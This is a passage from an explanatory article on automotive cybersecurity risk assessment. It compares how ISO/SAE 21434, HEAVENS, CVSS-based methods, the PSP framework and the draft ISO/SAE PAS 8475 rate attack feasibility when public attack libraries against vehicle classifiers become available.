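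Using feasibility to describe a single attack and counting scale under impact may not work. The highest impact rating is severe, and a single crash can reach it, so an attack on a whole fleet may be rated no higher.

Breier and Hou account for scale with an input they call *leverage*. Leverage is extended if the attack reveals a secret that many cars share, makes it possible to attack others without physical access, or defeats a check that other protections depend on. Otherwise it is local. Extended leverage adds no points, but if the impact is also major or severe, the company must have demonstrated evidence before it credits the product with resistance.

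By analogy, a classifier used in every car of the same model would have extended leverage. A manufacturer can reduce the leverage of a shared key by giving each car its own key. Giving each car its own classifier would be much less practical, because each separately trained version would need its own safety tests.

Leverage covers the spread of an attack across a fleet better than it covers the reuse of a library against different manufacturers' products. For a manufacturer rating only its own cars, reuse against other manufacturers' products matters mostly because attackers may already have experience, which the analyst can reflect in the time and expertise scores.

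### Comparing the remedies

Scoring the two phases separately preserves the most information. The analyst would record 27 points for the first attacker and 11 for the follower, showing how much the score depends on publication. Separate scoring takes more work, and the follower's score is a guess until somebody has repeated the attack.

Rating attacks for the follower by default requires only one score per attack. But if the rating already assumes that the attack is easy to repeat, it won't change when an attack library is released. That is sensible for a car with a long service life, but less useful to a team deciding which of this month's releases deserves attention, because a method with public code and one without could get the same score.

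HEAVENS, another risk-assessment method for vehicles, already has finer bands. As Röttgermann and colleagues describe it, HEAVENS scores expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment from 0 to 3 each and leaves out elapsed time. A total of 0 or 1 is rated critical, 2 or 3 high, and 4 to 6 medium. The table applies HEAVENS to a printed patch used against a published classifier, without counting self-written software as equipment.

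| What is public | HEAVENS total | HEAVENS level | Car standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper without code | 3 | high | high |
| A library | 2 | high | high |
| A one-command tool | 1 | critical | high |

HEAVENS gives the one-command tool its own level but can't account for the weeks that a library saves. Röttgermann and colleagues also merge the critical level with the high level to match the car standard, so the one-command tool no longer has a separate level.

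They compared the two methods for all 256 combinations of the four factors. The ratings agreed in 189 combinations and never differed by more than one level. But they set elapsed time to half the sum of the other four scores instead of estimating it, so the comparison can't show how well the methods agree when a toolkit saves time without changing those scores.

Another remedy is to record which tools are available. CVSS 3.1 has an Exploit Code Maturity field for this, but it isn't part of the exploitability formula that the car standard borrows. Malacario and colleagues at Italy's national cybersecurity agency argue that mature exploit code reduces the time, expertise, product knowledge and equipment an attacker needs.

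They then tried to predict attack potential from CVSS scores, using 20 weaknesses that one evaluator had rated. Their best formula gave the right level for 12. It left out Exploit Code Maturity, so the result doesn't show whether a field for tools would help. They suggest EPSS as a possible substitute for Exploit Code Maturity, but EPSS predicts whether attackers will use a weakness, so the substitution would mix the likelihood of an attack with the effort it takes.

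A tool field is safer if it only records the tool and doesn't change the score. An analyst who has already lowered the expertise score because of a library would count that library twice by subtracting more points for it. Breier and Hou avoid this with a yes-or-no entry for whether there is a known attack on the same component family. A "yes" can raise the required evidence from documented to demonstrated.

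For classifiers, the answer would nearly always be yes, because PGD is so general. A more useful entry would distinguish between a paper, research code, a maintained library and a finished attack on the product in question.

*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) uses public interest in an attack to adjust the feasibility table. Its program searches Twitter for hashtags such as #dpfdelete, which refers to removing a diesel car's particulate filter. It ranks attacks by the posts' views and interactions, then changes the table's weights. It changes the weights only for attacks that the owner knows about and approves, because those are the ones people discuss openly.

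Their demonstration concerns reprogramming an engine computer, an attack that gets a low rating from its attack vector because it requires physical access. The program raised that rating. When the researchers included only recent posts, attacks through the car's diagnostic port overtook physical ones. This suggests that the program can detect changes in which attacks are popular, but popularity doesn't measure the effort an attack takes. A library may be popular because researchers use it, and few owners would pay to make their own car miss a stop sign.

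The framework also estimates whether selling an attack would be profitable:

break-even sales = fixed cost × number of competing sellers / (price − cost per sale)

For example, suppose a seller spends €50,000 developing an attack, charges €500 and pays €100 per sale. With no competitors, the seller breaks even after 125 sales. If public code reduces the development cost to €10,000, 25 sales are enough. A toolkit would affect this part of the framework most directly. This part could help a manufacturer estimate which attacks people will sell, but it is of little use for attacks that nobody sells.

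Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022), in *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, keep the standard's method but add their own interpretations and extend the examples in its annex. Breier and Hou describe the result as modified scales. Revised scales could remove the jump in elapsed time without a new method, but a manufacturer and its suppliers would have to adopt the same ones. Otherwise, two companies could rate the same attack differently even when they agree about the work involved.

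### Targeted attack feasibility

The standards bodies are working on a related document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475. It introduces *targeted attack feasibility*, the rating a product should achieve once its security controls are in place (Wooderson, 2025, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*). A manufacturer could use this target to tell a supplier how strong those controls have to be. The target doesn't change how analysts add up the points.

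A new public toolkit could make a product miss its attack feasibility target. Suppose a manufacturer asks for a low rating and the supplier's camera scores 21 points. If a new library lowers the score by 6 points to 15, the rating becomes medium, even though the camera still meets the design that both companies approved. Their agreement should therefore state which public tools the rating assumes and who must act when a new one appears.

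In December 2025, Wooderson expected ISO/SAE PAS 8475 to be published in the first quarter of 2026, but DIN's *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), dated July, is still a draft. Breier and Hou describe the document as under publication. Even after it is published, companies won't have to apply the concept, which GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) lists in an annex as "informative only".

A new edition of ISO/SAE 21434 would be a better opportunity to revise the example values themselves. Krzeszewski (2025), who chairs an SAE committee on vehicle cybersecurity, listed a second edition among the topics of a January 2025 talk.
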